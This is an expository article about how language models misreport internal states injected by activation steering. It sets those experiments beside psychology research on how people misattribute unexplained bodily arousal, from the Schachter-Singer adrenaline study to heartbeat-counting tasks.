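# How language models misattribute internal states injected by steering

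## Injected states and what a model says about them

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or changing the text it reads. A researcher adds a vector (a long list of numbers) to the model's internal activations, and the model continues its computation from the altered state. Most uses are practical, such as making a model more honest or less inclined to flatter. Some researchers now use the technique to test self-knowledge by putting a model into a known state and then asking the model about it.

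A researcher tells a model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then adds a vector that represents bread and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The model answers that it detects a thought about an apple. This exchange is an illustration, but it reflects the results of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which ran the test on two large open models with 821 concepts, including bread. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer from both models. In the example, the model is right that there was an injection, though nothing in the conversation showed that this trial had one. It is wrong about the content of the injected thought, but it states both claims equally fluently.

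### Making a concept vector and adding it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers (62 in Gemma3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google). Each layer takes the stream as input and adds to it, and some of what it adds comes from earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A change to the stream at one layer therefore changes the input to every later layer.

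Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. Working with Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found such directions by a simple subtraction. To get bread, he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 unrelated words, from desks to enigmas, and took the average away:

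v = a(bread) − a(baseline)

The subtraction removes whatever all these prompts share, for instance that each is a request and that a reply is about to begin. The remainder is meant to represent mostly bread, though Lindsey concedes that such a vector may carry other meanings for the model. Because the recording is made when the model is about to talk about bread, the vector probably contains a push towards saying the word as well as a representation of bread itself.

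Adding the vector takes one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and α sets the strength. With a toy stream of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 4), a concept vector v = (0.5, 1, 0) and α = 2, the result is h′ = (3, 1, 4). The researcher usually repeats the addition at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply.

Concept vectors differ in length, so the same α pushes harder for one concept than for another, and "strength 4" in one paper need not match "strength 4" in the next. A more informative measure is the size of the addition relative to the size of the normal activation, α‖v‖ / ‖h‖, which is about 0.49 in the toy case. The usable range is fairly narrow. An addition that is too small has no visible effect, while one that is too large produces what Lindsey calls "brain damage", where the model rambles about the concept or writes garbled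 text.

Injecting a state gives researchers a known answer to check a model's self-report against. Ordinary self-reports are very hard to check, as Comșa and Shanahan (2025) found in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* when they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Its claim to have started from the key characteristics of elephants is harder to check, because nobody knows what internal event would make it true. A model trained on many human accounts of writing can produce a similar account without drawing on its own internal states.

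When experimenters inject a state, they know what they injected and when, and they can run the same prompt without it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inject a vector during the first turn of a conversation whose text they fixed in advance, then remove it before asking their question. The transcript up to that point is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answers comes through the model's internal state. The method is artificial, however, because models don't encounter concept injection in training, and success or failure on such a trial doesn't necessarily apply to states that arise in the ordinary way.

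### Scoring the answers

Suppose a researcher runs ten trials, five with an injection and five without. The answers below are invented.

| Trial | Injected | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bread | Yes, about bread | detection, right name |
| 2 | bread | Yes, about an apple | detection, wrong name |
| 3 | silver | Yes, though it is hard to say what | detection, no name |
| 4 | volcanoes | No | miss |
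| 5 | oceans | No, everything is as calm as the sea | miss |
| 6 | nothing | Yes, about an elephant | false positive |
| 7 to 10 | nothing | No | correct denial |

The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of trials without an injection on which it reports one anyway, here 1 out of 5, or 20%. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, write these as P(detect | injection) and P(detect | no injection), and they credit a model with introspective awareness only where the first exceeds the second. A model that reported an injection on every trial would not meet this criterion, because both rates would be 100%. The gap in the table is 40 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with only five trials per condition.

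Identification means naming the right concept. Models do this in 20% of injection trials and in about a third of the trials where they detect an injection. The second figure is the more relevant one for deciding how far to trust a concept that a model volunteers. Macar and colleagues also measure forced identification, in which they write the start of the model's reply, affirming the injection and breaking off at "The thought is about", and let the model finish it. A model that would otherwise have answered no may still name the right concept.

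Correctly naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. As Macar and colleagues point out, a bread vector added in a late layer disposes the model to say "bread" whatever the question, whereas it has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Most attention therefore goes to detection, where the model is asked whether a state has been injected. But an injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question, and the ordinary false positive rate would miss this because it comes from trials with no vector. One can test for this by leaving the vector in and asking a question whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the small open models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the push towards yes was practically the same on both kinds of question, so a yes from those models is no evidence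 of detection, though larger models may well differ.

Researchers usually have another language model grade the replies, but the grading rules vary from paper to paper. Lindsey counts a success only if the reply is coherent and reports the injection before or as it mentions the concept. Lederman and Mahowald discard incoherent replies before computing a detection rate, and their grader accepts "cold" as a correct answer when the injected concept is snow. If 100 injection trials yield 50 garbled replies and 20 clear detections, the detection rate is 20% when garbled replies count as failures and 40% when they are discarded.

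### Four ways a report can fail

The simplest failure is when the model doesn't notice the injected state. Sometimes the injection is too weak. In other cases it visibly affects the model's wording, but the model still denies that anything was injected. With an "ocean" vector in place, one of Lindsey's models reported no injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Or the model detects the state and names it wrongly, as with bread and apple. The wrong name has to come from somewhere, and a word that the model tends to produce anyway is the obvious candidate. (A habit of guessing "apple" could even earn a correct mark by luck, since Lederman and Mahowald's concepts include "fruit" and "banana" and their grader accepts related words.)

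A model can also identify the content of an injected state but get its source wrong, attributing it to the prompt or the user. With a "secrecy" vector injected, Claude Opus 4.1 described concealment and hiddenness, but suggested that these might only come from its own reflection on the nature of the task, which was plausible but wrong. Models can also mistake a prompt's effect for an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used only the prompt to push four open models towards a concept, and the models frequently attributed the result to an injection that had not happened.

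Lastly, a model may mistake the injected state for its own intention. Lindsey showed this by inserting the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asking whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model calls the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector over the text before the word, the model said the word was intentional and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. This is also an error about the source, since an intention is a kind of source. But asking the model whether it detects an injected state would probably never expose this error. Its answers suggest it finds nothing unusual to report, so the experimenter has to ask whether it meant what it said.

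False positives are different because those trials have no injected state to be wrong about. Confabulation, a fluent false account given without intent to deceive, can accompany any of the four failures or a success. When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly linked an "all caps" vector to loudness, it also called the injection "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm or refute.

### What would count as introspection

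Three of Lindsey's four conditions are that a model's description of its internal state be accurate, grounded and internal. A description is grounded if it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so is accurate but not grounded. The influence is internal if it doesn't pass through text the model has already written. One model injected with an "amphitheaters" vector denied any injection, wrote the word mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. Any reader of the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

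The remaining condition, metacognitive representation, is the most demanding because the model must register that it is in the state, not merely turn the state into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word comes out as "love". The answer is true, and the state caused it, but the model recognised nothing until it had produced the word. Asking whether it notices anything unusual adds a step, because steering the model towards "love" does not directly make it more likely to say "yes". Lindsey treats the answers to such questions as indirect evidence and does not claim to have shown the representation itself.

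These conditions apply separately to each part of a report. In the bread trial, the "yes" may satisfy the first three conditions and perhaps the fourth, while "apple" is inaccurate. If the model had said "bread", the name would have been accurate and grounded, but it might still have been just another instance of the "love" case.

Under Comșa and Shanahan's less demanding "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. In their example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and inferred from how wild the sentence was whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to this definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. If someone takes a sleeper's temperature and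 shows them the reading when they wake, the sleeper's correct report of a fever would count as introspection under the lightweight definition, which seems wrong. Song and colleagues require a process more reliable than any available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less.

A model has privileged access to a state when it has information about that state that the visible text alone could not supply. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives a strict definition with two conditions. An observer who has only the model's input and output cannot reliably recover the quantity, and the model can, because its internal states encode it. The paper's everyday example is hunger, which the hungry person knows directly but others must infer from the person's face or words.

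Injection trials largely meet this standard by design, at least until the reply mentions the injected concept. Singh and colleagues agree but argue that meeting it is not enough. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its state passed a threshold would reliably detect injections without monitoring its own states in any interesting sense. That program might satisfy an engineer who wants an alarm, but not a philosopher who wants to know whether the model represents its own states. Researchers can study misattribution without settling this dispute, because misattribution requires only a real state with a known cause and a report that names a different cause.

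### The comparison with unexplained arousal

People can be in a similar position. The psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer developed the two-factor theory of emotion, which *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. In this theory, an emotion combines bodily arousal with a cognitive label, a reason that the person finds for the arousal in the situation. For example, someone whose heart is racing feels fear because there is a snake. If the true cause is hidden, the person has to find a label in whatever else is around. Schachter and Singer set out to test this by giving people adrenaline without telling them what it would do. In an injection trial, the vector corresponds to the drug and the conversation to the surroundings. The analogy is loose in at least two respects. Arousal of this kind is compatible with many emotions, whereas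 a bread vector has its own content, which a model might in principle identify directly. People also have nerves that carry signals from the heart, but nobody trained these models to sense an addition to the residual stream, so it is a little surprising that they ever report one correctly.

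## Experiments on unexplained arousal in people

In 1924 the Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón described the effects of injecting 210 patients with adrenaline. About 70% reported only physical symptoms, such as a pounding heart. Most of the others said they felt "as if" they were afraid, while knowing that they weren't. Schachter and Singer thought real emotion was so rare because the patients could explain their symptoms by the injection. They thought someone with the same symptoms and no explanation would look for one, and would probably find it in whatever was going on at the time.

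Their two-factor theory therefore predicts that unexplained arousal can become joy in one setting and anger in another. It also predicts that people who know the true cause won't label their arousal this way, and that an amusing or upsetting situation produces emotion only to the extent that the person is aroused. The first prediction made the theory famous, but it is also the part of the theory with the least evidence.

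### The adrenaline experiment

For *Cognitive, Social, and Physiological Determinants of Emotional State* (1962), Schachter and Singer recruited 184 male students and told them the study tested how a vitamin compound called "Suproxin" affected eyesight. A doctor then injected each man with either adrenaline or salt water. Adrenaline raises the pulse within a few minutes and often makes the hands shake and the face flush.

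Schachter and Singer told the men who got adrenaline different things about the shot. The informed group heard truthfully that their hands would shake and their hearts would pound. The ignorant group heard that the shot was harmless and had no side effects. The misinformed group heard that they might have numb feet, itching and a slight headache. Schachter and Singer included this group, only in the euphoric setting, to check whether hearing any list of symptoms changes how people feel. The men who got salt water heard the same thing as the ignorant group.

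Each man then waited in a room with another student who was secretly working for the experimenters. In the euphoric setting, this confederate threw balls of paper at a wastebasket, flew paper planes and played with a hula hoop. In the angry setting, both filled in an increasingly insulting questionnaire. One question was how many men the participant's mother had had affairs with, and the lowest option was "4 and under". The confederate complained throughout, then tore up his copy and walked out.

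Observers behind a one-way mirror scored how much each participant joined in. The participant then rated how happy and how irritated he felt, each from 0 to 4. The figures below are the mean happiness rating minus the mean irritation rating, so they can range from −4 to 4.

| Injection and what the man heard | Euphoric setting | Angry setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline, true effects | 0.98 | 1.91 |
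| Adrenaline, no effects | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Adrenaline, false effects | 1.90 | not run |
| Salt water, no effects | 1.61 | 1.63 |

Among the men who got adrenaline, the results seem to support the theory. In the euphoric setting, those who didn't know why their hearts were pounding were clearly happier than those who did. The misinformed men had also heard a list of symptoms and were the happiest of all, so hearing a list probably didn't make the informed men less happy. In the angry setting, the ignorant men were less happy than the informed men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

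The last row shows the placebo group, which serves as a control, like the trials without a vector in a concept injection experiment. Salt water doesn't affect the pulse, so these men should have been much less emotional than the ignorant group. They were only 0.17 points less happy in the euphoric setting and 0.24 points happier in the angry one, and neither difference was significant. We therefore can't conclude from these ratings that the adrenaline contributed anything to the men's feelings.

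It is also odd that every group in the angry setting reported being, on average, more happy than irritated, even though the men had just read insults about their mothers. Schachter and Singer suggested that the students were taking part for course credit and didn't want to risk it by complaining. They put more weight on behaviour, which matched their prediction in the angry setting. The best evidence in the paper is that the ignorant men scored 2.28 on an index of anger there, significantly more than the placebo group's 0.79, while the informed men scored −0.18. The ignorant men in the euphoric setting were only slightly more active than the placebo group (18.3 against 16.0 on an index of how wildly they joined in).

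Schachter and Singer gave two reasonable explanations for the weak contrast. Some of the ignorant men had guessed that the shot caused their symptoms, so they were in effect informed. And the men who got salt water could still be aroused by the paper planes or insults. Leaving out the men who had guessed made the results stronger, but Schachter and Singer did this after seeing the data and removed people from only one side of the comparison.

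*Deconstructing the "Two Factors"* (Dror, 2017) argues that Schachter, who had previously worked on social influence, acted out his model of it in the experiment and then generalised it into a theory about cognition. That would explain why the experiment supplied the "cognition" through another person in a strong mood. It also leaves open whether an aroused man reasons his way to a label or simply catches the mood of the man next to him, which weakens the paper's case.

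Dror also found a May 1962 letter in which Schachter complained about the printed article. Several of its tables carried the note "ns", for "not significant", and Schachter wrote that the note was meaningless because "Nothing was tested". He was objecting to the label on particular comparisons, and the paper did test its main ones. The blog Replication Index, which examines the reliability of psychological findings, quotes the letter as part of an argument that the theory never had any empirical support, but the letter doesn't justify so broad a claim.

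The blog's more damaging evidence comes from a follow-up, also from 1962, in which Schachter and Ladd Wheeler gave people adrenaline, salt water or a sedative before showing them a funny film. The adrenaline group looked the most amused and the sedated group the least, but the difference between adrenaline and salt water wasn't significant. In the same article, Schachter and Wheeler conceded that the differences from placebo in the original experiment were significant "at best, at borderline levels".

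### Unexplained arousal feels bad

Two modified replications appeared in 1979. In *Affective Consequences of Inadequately Explained Physiological Arousal*, Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo gave men adrenaline and repeated the euphoric setting, in which a confederate acted cheerful. Men with no adequate explanation for their symptoms were no more likely than men given a placebo to pick up the confederate's good mood, and larger doses of adrenaline made them feel worse.

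In *Negative Emotional Biasing of Unexplained Arousal*, Christina Maslach used hypnosis instead of a drug. She suggested to highly hypnotisable people that they would feel aroused at a certain cue and forget why. They then met a happy or an angry confederate. Those who couldn't explain their arousal reported negative feelings with either confederate. Schachter and Singer disputed both studies in a reply in the same journal.

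If Marshall, Zimbardo and Maslach are right, the situation can't turn unexplained arousal into just any emotion, because a racing heart for no apparent reason is already alarming. *Psychophysiological Consequences of Unexplained Arousal* (1993) is consistent with this view. Nine highly hypnotisable people and nine controls received suggestions of a faster heart and faster breathing, both with and without amnesia for the source. When they couldn't remember the source, the hypnotisable group reported worse moods and blamed the wrong causes. But the experiment was very small, and their measured arousal was also higher when they couldn't explain it, so the extra arousal may account for part of the bad mood.

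Savage, Felsenheimer and colleagues (2026) keep the idea in their review, *Making Sense of Sensation*, and separate attribution, deciding what caused a bodily sensation, from appraisal, deciding whether it is good or bad for oneself. They suggest that when no single cause stands out, people search more widely, end up with several possible causes and tend to judge the sensation negatively. So someone can feel strongly about a sensation without having settled on any cause, right or wrong.

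### Supplying a false cause

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists repeatedly tried to make frightened people less afraid by persuading them that a pill or a loud noise was making their hearts race. The experiments often used the threat of an electric shock to frighten people, and the persuasion often seemed to work.

Calvert-Boyanowsky and Leventhal (1975), in *The Role of Information in Attenuating Behavioral Responses to Stress*, doubted that misattribution explains why people are calmer when told that a noise causes their symptoms. These people usually also hear an accurate description of the symptoms, and knowing what to expect might be calming in itself. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters told 80 women to expect either the real symptoms of arousal or irrelevant ones, and blamed the symptoms either on noise or on the threat of shock. Women who heard about the real symptoms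 made less effort to avoid the shock, whichever cause the experimenters had named. Detailed questioning revealed no sign that the women differed in what they thought had aroused them.

In a second experiment, with 40 women, those who were told that noise would arouse them, but who then heard only a quiet noise, spent more time avoiding the shock than any other group. Presumably they didn't believe the false explanation because the noise was too faint to cause a pounding heart.

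Cotton (1981), in *A Review of Research on Schachter's Theory of Emotion*, concluded that the research as a whole didn't support Schachter's theory well but hadn't disproved it either. He thought the misattribution procedure was very effective, though its theoretical basis was still in doubt. He added that the most widely cited studies were generally of limited value and that some little-known ones were much more important.

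### The swaying bridge

The best-known of the later studies used a high bridge instead of a drug to produce arousal. Dutton and Aron (1974), in *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety*, sent an attractive woman to interview men on two bridges near Vancouver. One was a narrow suspension bridge, 450 feet long, which swayed and tilted 230 feet above rocks and rapids. The other was a solid cedar bridge ten feet above a stream. Each man wrote a short story about a picture of a woman covering her face. The interviewer then gave him her phone number and invited him to call if he wanted to talk further.

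Men on the suspension bridge put more sexual content into their stories, averaging 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.41 for men on the cedar bridge. Of the men who took the phone number, 9 of 18 from the suspension bridge called it, compared with 2 of 16 from the cedar bridge. There was no significant difference when the interviewer was male. Dutton and Aron interpreted the results to mean that the men on the suspension bridge had relabelled their fear as attraction.

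However, the men had chosen which bridge to cross, and thrill-seekers may be more likely both to choose a high bridge and to phone a stranger. To address this, Dutton and Aron ran a second study entirely at the suspension bridge, comparing men on the bridge with men who had crossed it at least ten minutes earlier. The story scores again differed (2.99 on the bridge against 1.92 in the comparison group). Of the men on the bridge, 13 of 20 called, and Dutton and Aron report that 7 of 23 in the comparison group did.

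Szczucka (2012), in *Attraction at First Fright?*, noticed that only 19 men in the comparison group had taken the number, so the correct proportion of callers is 7 of 19. With this correction, the difference in calls is no longer significant (p = 0.08). She treats this as a failure to replicate the first study, which seems harsh, since the odds of calling were still about three times as high for men on the bridge. The sample was probably too small to settle the matter. There are other signs of carelessness, such as mean scores of 0.80 and 0.61 for the stories written for the male interviewer, which are impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

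Szczucka's theoretical objections are stronger. The phone calls came some time after the interview, when the men's hearts had presumably slowed down. And a man on a swaying bridge 230 feet up can easily tell why his heart is pounding. When Dutton and Aron asked other men how afraid they had been on that bridge, the average answer was 65 out of 100. By Schachter and Singer's account, this arousal was well explained, so the men should have had little to misattribute. Dutton and Aron were aware of the conflict. They were testing Aron's broader hypothesis that people relabel strong emotions as attraction whenever a suitable person is present and the danger doesn't take up all their attention.

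In their third experiment, held indoors, male students expected either a painful shock or a mild tingle, alongside a woman who was supposedly another participant. Those who expected pain were more eager to date and kiss her (3.4 to 3.7 out of 5, against 2.7 to 2.9). They were also less anxious than men who waited with another man. Dutton and Aron thought relabelling the fear as attraction might have reduced it. Kenrick and Cialdini (1977), in *Romantic Attraction*, suggested that in such experiments the woman's company might have reduced the fear and the men liked her for it, which would be ordinary reward learning and involve no mistake about causes.

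Kenrick and Cialdini then tried to reproduce the finding with Darwyn Linder. Their 1979 article, *Misattribution Under Fear-Producing Circumstances: Four Failures to Replicate*, reports that a frightening situation did not make the confederate more attractive in any of the four studies. FORRT, an open-science organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat Dutton and Aron's work and records the outcome as "failed".

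The atlas omits that Kenrick and Linder did find the effect ten years later. In *Arousal and Attraction* (Allen, Kenrick and colleagues, 1989), they used a method based on Dutton and Aron's, and frightened participants were more attracted to the confederate. They also added a new step, directing some participants' attention to the real source of their arousal. If misattribution were responsible, this should have removed the effect, but it made no difference, either with fear or, in a second study, with exercise. They concluded that arousal strengthens whatever response the situation already favours. On that view, a man can be more attracted to someone because his heart is racing without holding any belief about why it is racing.

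### Why delay matters

Dolf Zillmann's theory of excitation transfer predicts more specifically when people will misattribute arousal. Arousal fades slowly, and people are poor judges of how much remains. After exercise, there is a period when people feel fully recovered but their bodies are still aroused. If something exciting happens during that period, the leftover arousal adds to their reaction, and they attribute all of it to the new event.

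Cantor, Zillmann and Bryant (1975), in *Enhancement of Experienced Sexual Arousal in Response to Erotic Stimuli*, tested this by first measuring how people recover from a standard exercise. At first, people were highly aroused and knew that exercise was the reason. Later, their arousal was still well above normal, but they believed they had recovered. Eventually, they had in fact recovered. New participants then did the exercise and watched an erotic film at one of these three times. Those who watched it in the middle period reported the most sexual arousal and liked the film best.

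A small calculation shows why the peak comes in the middle. Suppose that the felt reaction to the film is

felt = F + R − C

where F is the arousal the film itself produces, R is what remains from the exercise and C is the part the person puts down to exercise. The numbers here are invented, with F = 30 throughout. Just after exercise R is 40, but the person credits all 40 to exercise, so the film feels like 30. In the middle period R has fallen to 15, but C is 0, and the film feels like 45. After full recovery R and C are both 0, and the film feels like 30 again. If arousal merely energised every response, the reaction should have been greatest right after exercise, when R was largest.

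This is hard to reconcile with Allen and colleagues, whose participants were more attracted even when they were attending to the true source. Foster and colleagues (1998) give the most convincing explanation in *Arousal and Attraction*. Their meta-analysis found that arousal increases attraction even when its source is fairly clear, but their review of experiments that varied the clarity of the source suggested a larger effect when the source is ambiguous. They proposed that arousal affects the judgement automatically and that people then correct for it if they know where it came from. In the terms above, C is often greater than 0 but less than R. Correcting takes effort, so distraction should interfere with it, and keeping people mentally busy did so in their own experiment.

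Delay also matters when nothing in the surroundings suggests an emotion. In *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal*, Sinclair and colleagues (1994) primed people by unobtrusively exposing them to positive, negative or neutral concepts. The participants then exercised or sat still, and rated their mood either immediately or after a delay. The primes did not influence ratings made immediately after exercise. People who exercised and then waited gave the most extreme ratings of any group, in the direction of their primes. The primes also influenced people who sat still, but this effect faded with time.

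So a recently activated idea can supply the label for arousal, provided the person no longer has the exercise in mind as an explanation. This is the closest human parallel to a model that takes its explanation from a word in the prompt. But priming research has a poor replication record. FORRT's *Studies Published in the 1970s* lists two failed replications of a 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer on how activated concepts affect impressions of other people, so the 1994 finding needs a large modern replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

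### How much misattribution remains

Newer experiments have mostly studied narrower effects. In *Conditions Under Which Arousal Does and Does Not Elevate Height Estimates*, Storbeck and Stefanucci (2014) aroused people with pictures and asked them to judge a height. Aroused people overestimated the height when looking down, but not when looking up from below, where there is no danger of falling. The effect lasted through a short delay but not a long one, and making people aware of the source of their arousal reduced the effect.

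Other attempts have failed. Inzlicht and Al-Khindi had reported that people's electrical brain response to their own mistakes changes when they can blame their anxiety on something else. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* (2016) did not reproduce this. In *Does Physiological Arousal Lead to Increased Catastrophic Misinterpretation?* (2020), a suspenseful film raised people's arousal but didn't make them more likely to read bodily sensations as signs of disaster, though the arousal may have worn off before they answered. The effect of arousal on attraction also differs between people. In two experiments with 117 and 401 people, Stinson, Hoplock and Huang (2021) found that stronger arousal made self-esteem a better predictor of how much someone wanted to connect with a stranger.

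Accounts of the classic studies often make the results look clearer than they were. Savage and colleagues describe the arousal in both the adrenaline and the bridge experiments as "hedonically neutral", meaning neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but men crossing the bridge rated their fear at 65 out of 100. In *How Emotions Are Made*, Lisa Feldman Barrett writes that Schachter and Singer's subjects experienced their arousal as anger or euphoria. She adds in an endnote, *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, that later experiments couldn't replicate this.

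In *The Schachter Theory of Emotion: Two Decades Later* (1983), Rainer Reisenzein found adequate support for only one of the theory's claims, that arousal from an irrelevant source can intensify an emotion when people misattribute the arousal. He found little evidence that labelling unexplained arousal can create an emotion. His conclusion has held up well. For example, arousal left over from a run can make a film more exciting, but it probably can't make a dull film infuriating. The intensifying effect shrinks when the true cause of the arousal is obvious, and it often disappears when people think of that cause while judging how they feel.

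## How people sense and explain states they did not cause

In the arousal experiments, a person has to notice that something in the body has changed and then work out why. Researchers have also tested these two abilities separately, and people often do badly at both.

### Counting heartbeats

Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition, is awkward to test because nobody else can feel the state in question. The most common method uses the heart, since a monitor can record what it really did. In the heartbeat counting task, people sit still and silently count their heartbeats over several short intervals, without touching a pulse. Each interval earns a score of

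1 − |actual beats − reported beats| / actual beats

and the average is the person's interoceptive accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

People can score well without feeling their heartbeats. Suppose someone's heart beats 72 times a minute and the intervals last 25, 35 and 45 seconds, so the true counts are 30, 42 and 54. A person who feels no beats but assumes that hearts beat about once a second will report 25, 35 and 45 and score 0.83, while a person who feels every other beat and reports only those will score 0.5.

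Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille, in *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes*, gave 123 students the usual task, then repeated it with instructions to report only beats they actually felt. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.30. When asked how they had done the original task, 91.8% said they had estimated their heart rate at least some of the time, and scores fell the most among those who had relied most on estimating. Guesswork may not explain the whole drop, because the new instructions may also have made students more cautious about counting faint beats that they did feel.

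Other experiments suggest that people report what they believe about their hearts. Desmedt and colleagues cite one in which changing the heart rates of patients with pacemakers did not change how many heartbeats they counted. In *Effects of heartbeat feedback on beliefs about heart rate* (2015), people received feedback about their heartbeats either immediately or after a delay. Only immediate feedback could have taught them to feel individual beats, but both kinds improved their counting by a similar amount, presumably because both taught them their heart rate.

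In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1999), experimenters showed some of 60 men heart-rate feedback that was too slow, and these men then counted their heartbeats less accurately than the others. The false feedback didn't affect performance on a second task, which used signal detection methods and leaves less room for guessing. In such tasks, people typically judge whether a series of tones is in time with their heartbeat. But most people perform near chance on them, according to *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations*, so it seems many people can barely feel their hearts at rest.

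People with panic disorder often score higher than others on heartbeat-counting tasks. Psychologists took this as a sign that these patients sense their bodies unusually well. In *From Accuracy to Expectation*, Prentice, Brewer and Murphy (2026) reinterpret the scores as a sign of what patients expect their hearts to be doing.

People's confidence is also not a good guide to how well they sense their bodies. *Knowing your own heart* (Garfinkel, Seth and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes how well people detect their heartbeats (accuracy), how good they think they are at sensing their bodies (sensibility) and how closely their confidence matches their accuracy (awareness). Among 80 people, these measures corresponded significantly only in the most accurate subgroup. *Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy*, a more recent comparison of three heartbeat tests, found that people who expected to do well at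 telling heartbeats apart from other signals did worse.

### Graded doses and saline

A resting heart produces a weak signal, so low scores don't show that people are equally bad at noticing a strong one. The psychiatrist Sahib Khalsa and colleagues make the signal stronger with isoproterenol, a drug related to adrenaline that speeds up the heart. *Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?* recommends it because it acts outside the brain and spinal cord. Researchers can also give it in short bursts. They usually give the alternatives continuously, which makes it hard to relate the dose to the response.

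The experimenters try to remove every outside clue about what a participant has received. In *The effect of meditation on regulation of internal body states*, they gave doses of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 micrograms, 3.5 minutes apart, and matched each series with five infusions of saline (salt water). A nurse delivered each infusion within 15 seconds, always with the same volume of fluid. In *Hemispheric divergence of interoceptive processing across psychiatric disorders*, six infusions came in random order, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which was which. Participants focused on their hearts and lungs and rated what they felt by turning a dial from 0 ("none or normal") to 10 ("most ever").

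*The Insular Cortex Dynamically Maps Changes in Cardiorespiratory Interoception* describes the human experiment closest to concept injection at several strengths. A minority of people reported increased sensations after saline, most did after 1 microgram of the drug, and everyone did after 2. Their dial ratings also followed their heart rate more closely as the dose rose. At 1 and 2 micrograms, people whose hearts sped up more gave higher ratings, but not with saline. So people detect a strong enough change, and their reports then give some information about its size. The saline reports look like false positives, probably from people who expected to feel something.

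The same dose affects some people more than others, so *Interoceptive Anxiety and Body Representation in Anorexia Nervosa* measures the dose that raises each person's heart rate by 25 beats a minute. Researchers who steer models similarly compare the size of an injection with the normal activation. The experiment also began with a very small dose and then saline, to get participants used to the procedure. Otherwise, the experimenters could have mistaken anxiety about the infusion itself for an effect of the drug.

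These experiments provide little evidence about misattribution, however. The participants had to detect a change, but they had an obvious explanation for it because they knew they might receive a drug that affects the heart. The experimenters also told them which sensations to watch.

### False heartbeats

Stuart Valins did the reverse in *Cognitive Effects of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1966), giving men false evidence that they were aroused. He showed them slides of semi-nude women and played sounds that he said were their own heartbeats. The rate changed markedly for half of the slides and stayed steady for the rest. The men found the women more attractive in the slides where the rate had changed, and they tended to choose those pictures when he offered them some to keep. The effect was much weaker in men who heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats. Valins concluded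 that believing your heart has reacted is enough to change how you feel.

Later experiments often reproduced the ratings but cast doubt on this explanation. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, suspected that participants were doing what the experimenter seemed to want. They found the effect with only five seconds of feedback, which earlier researchers had thought too short for people to search a picture for the cause of their apparent arousal. They also varied the instructions, the pictures and the supposed source of the sounds in 17 ways, and the effect appeared in many conditions where the theory gave no clear reason to expect it. Parkinson and Colgan, in *False autonomic feedback*, showed people pictures of animals and found that they generally reacted more strongly to those accompanied by a rising tone. Perhaps a change in sound makes a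 picture more noticeable.

The effect on behaviour is weaker still. In 1967 Valins and Ray played false heartbeats to people with a fear of snakes, implying that their hearts stayed calm when they saw pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a control group did. But *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* repeated the main conditions, added two more groups, and found no significant differences on any measure of fear.

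### Feeling as inference

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett have each argued that bodily feelings are partly guesses. The brain receives noisy signals from the body and combines them with what it already expects, and the result is what the person feels. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average:

felt = w × signal + (1 − w) × expectation

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the brain treats the signal as more reliable. Suppose you expect your heart to be beating 70 times a minute and the signal indicates 100. If w is 0.25, it will feel like 77.5. If w is 0.9, it will feel like 97. This would explain why people rely mostly on their beliefs when they count their resting heartbeats, but easily notice the effect of a large dose of isoproterenol.

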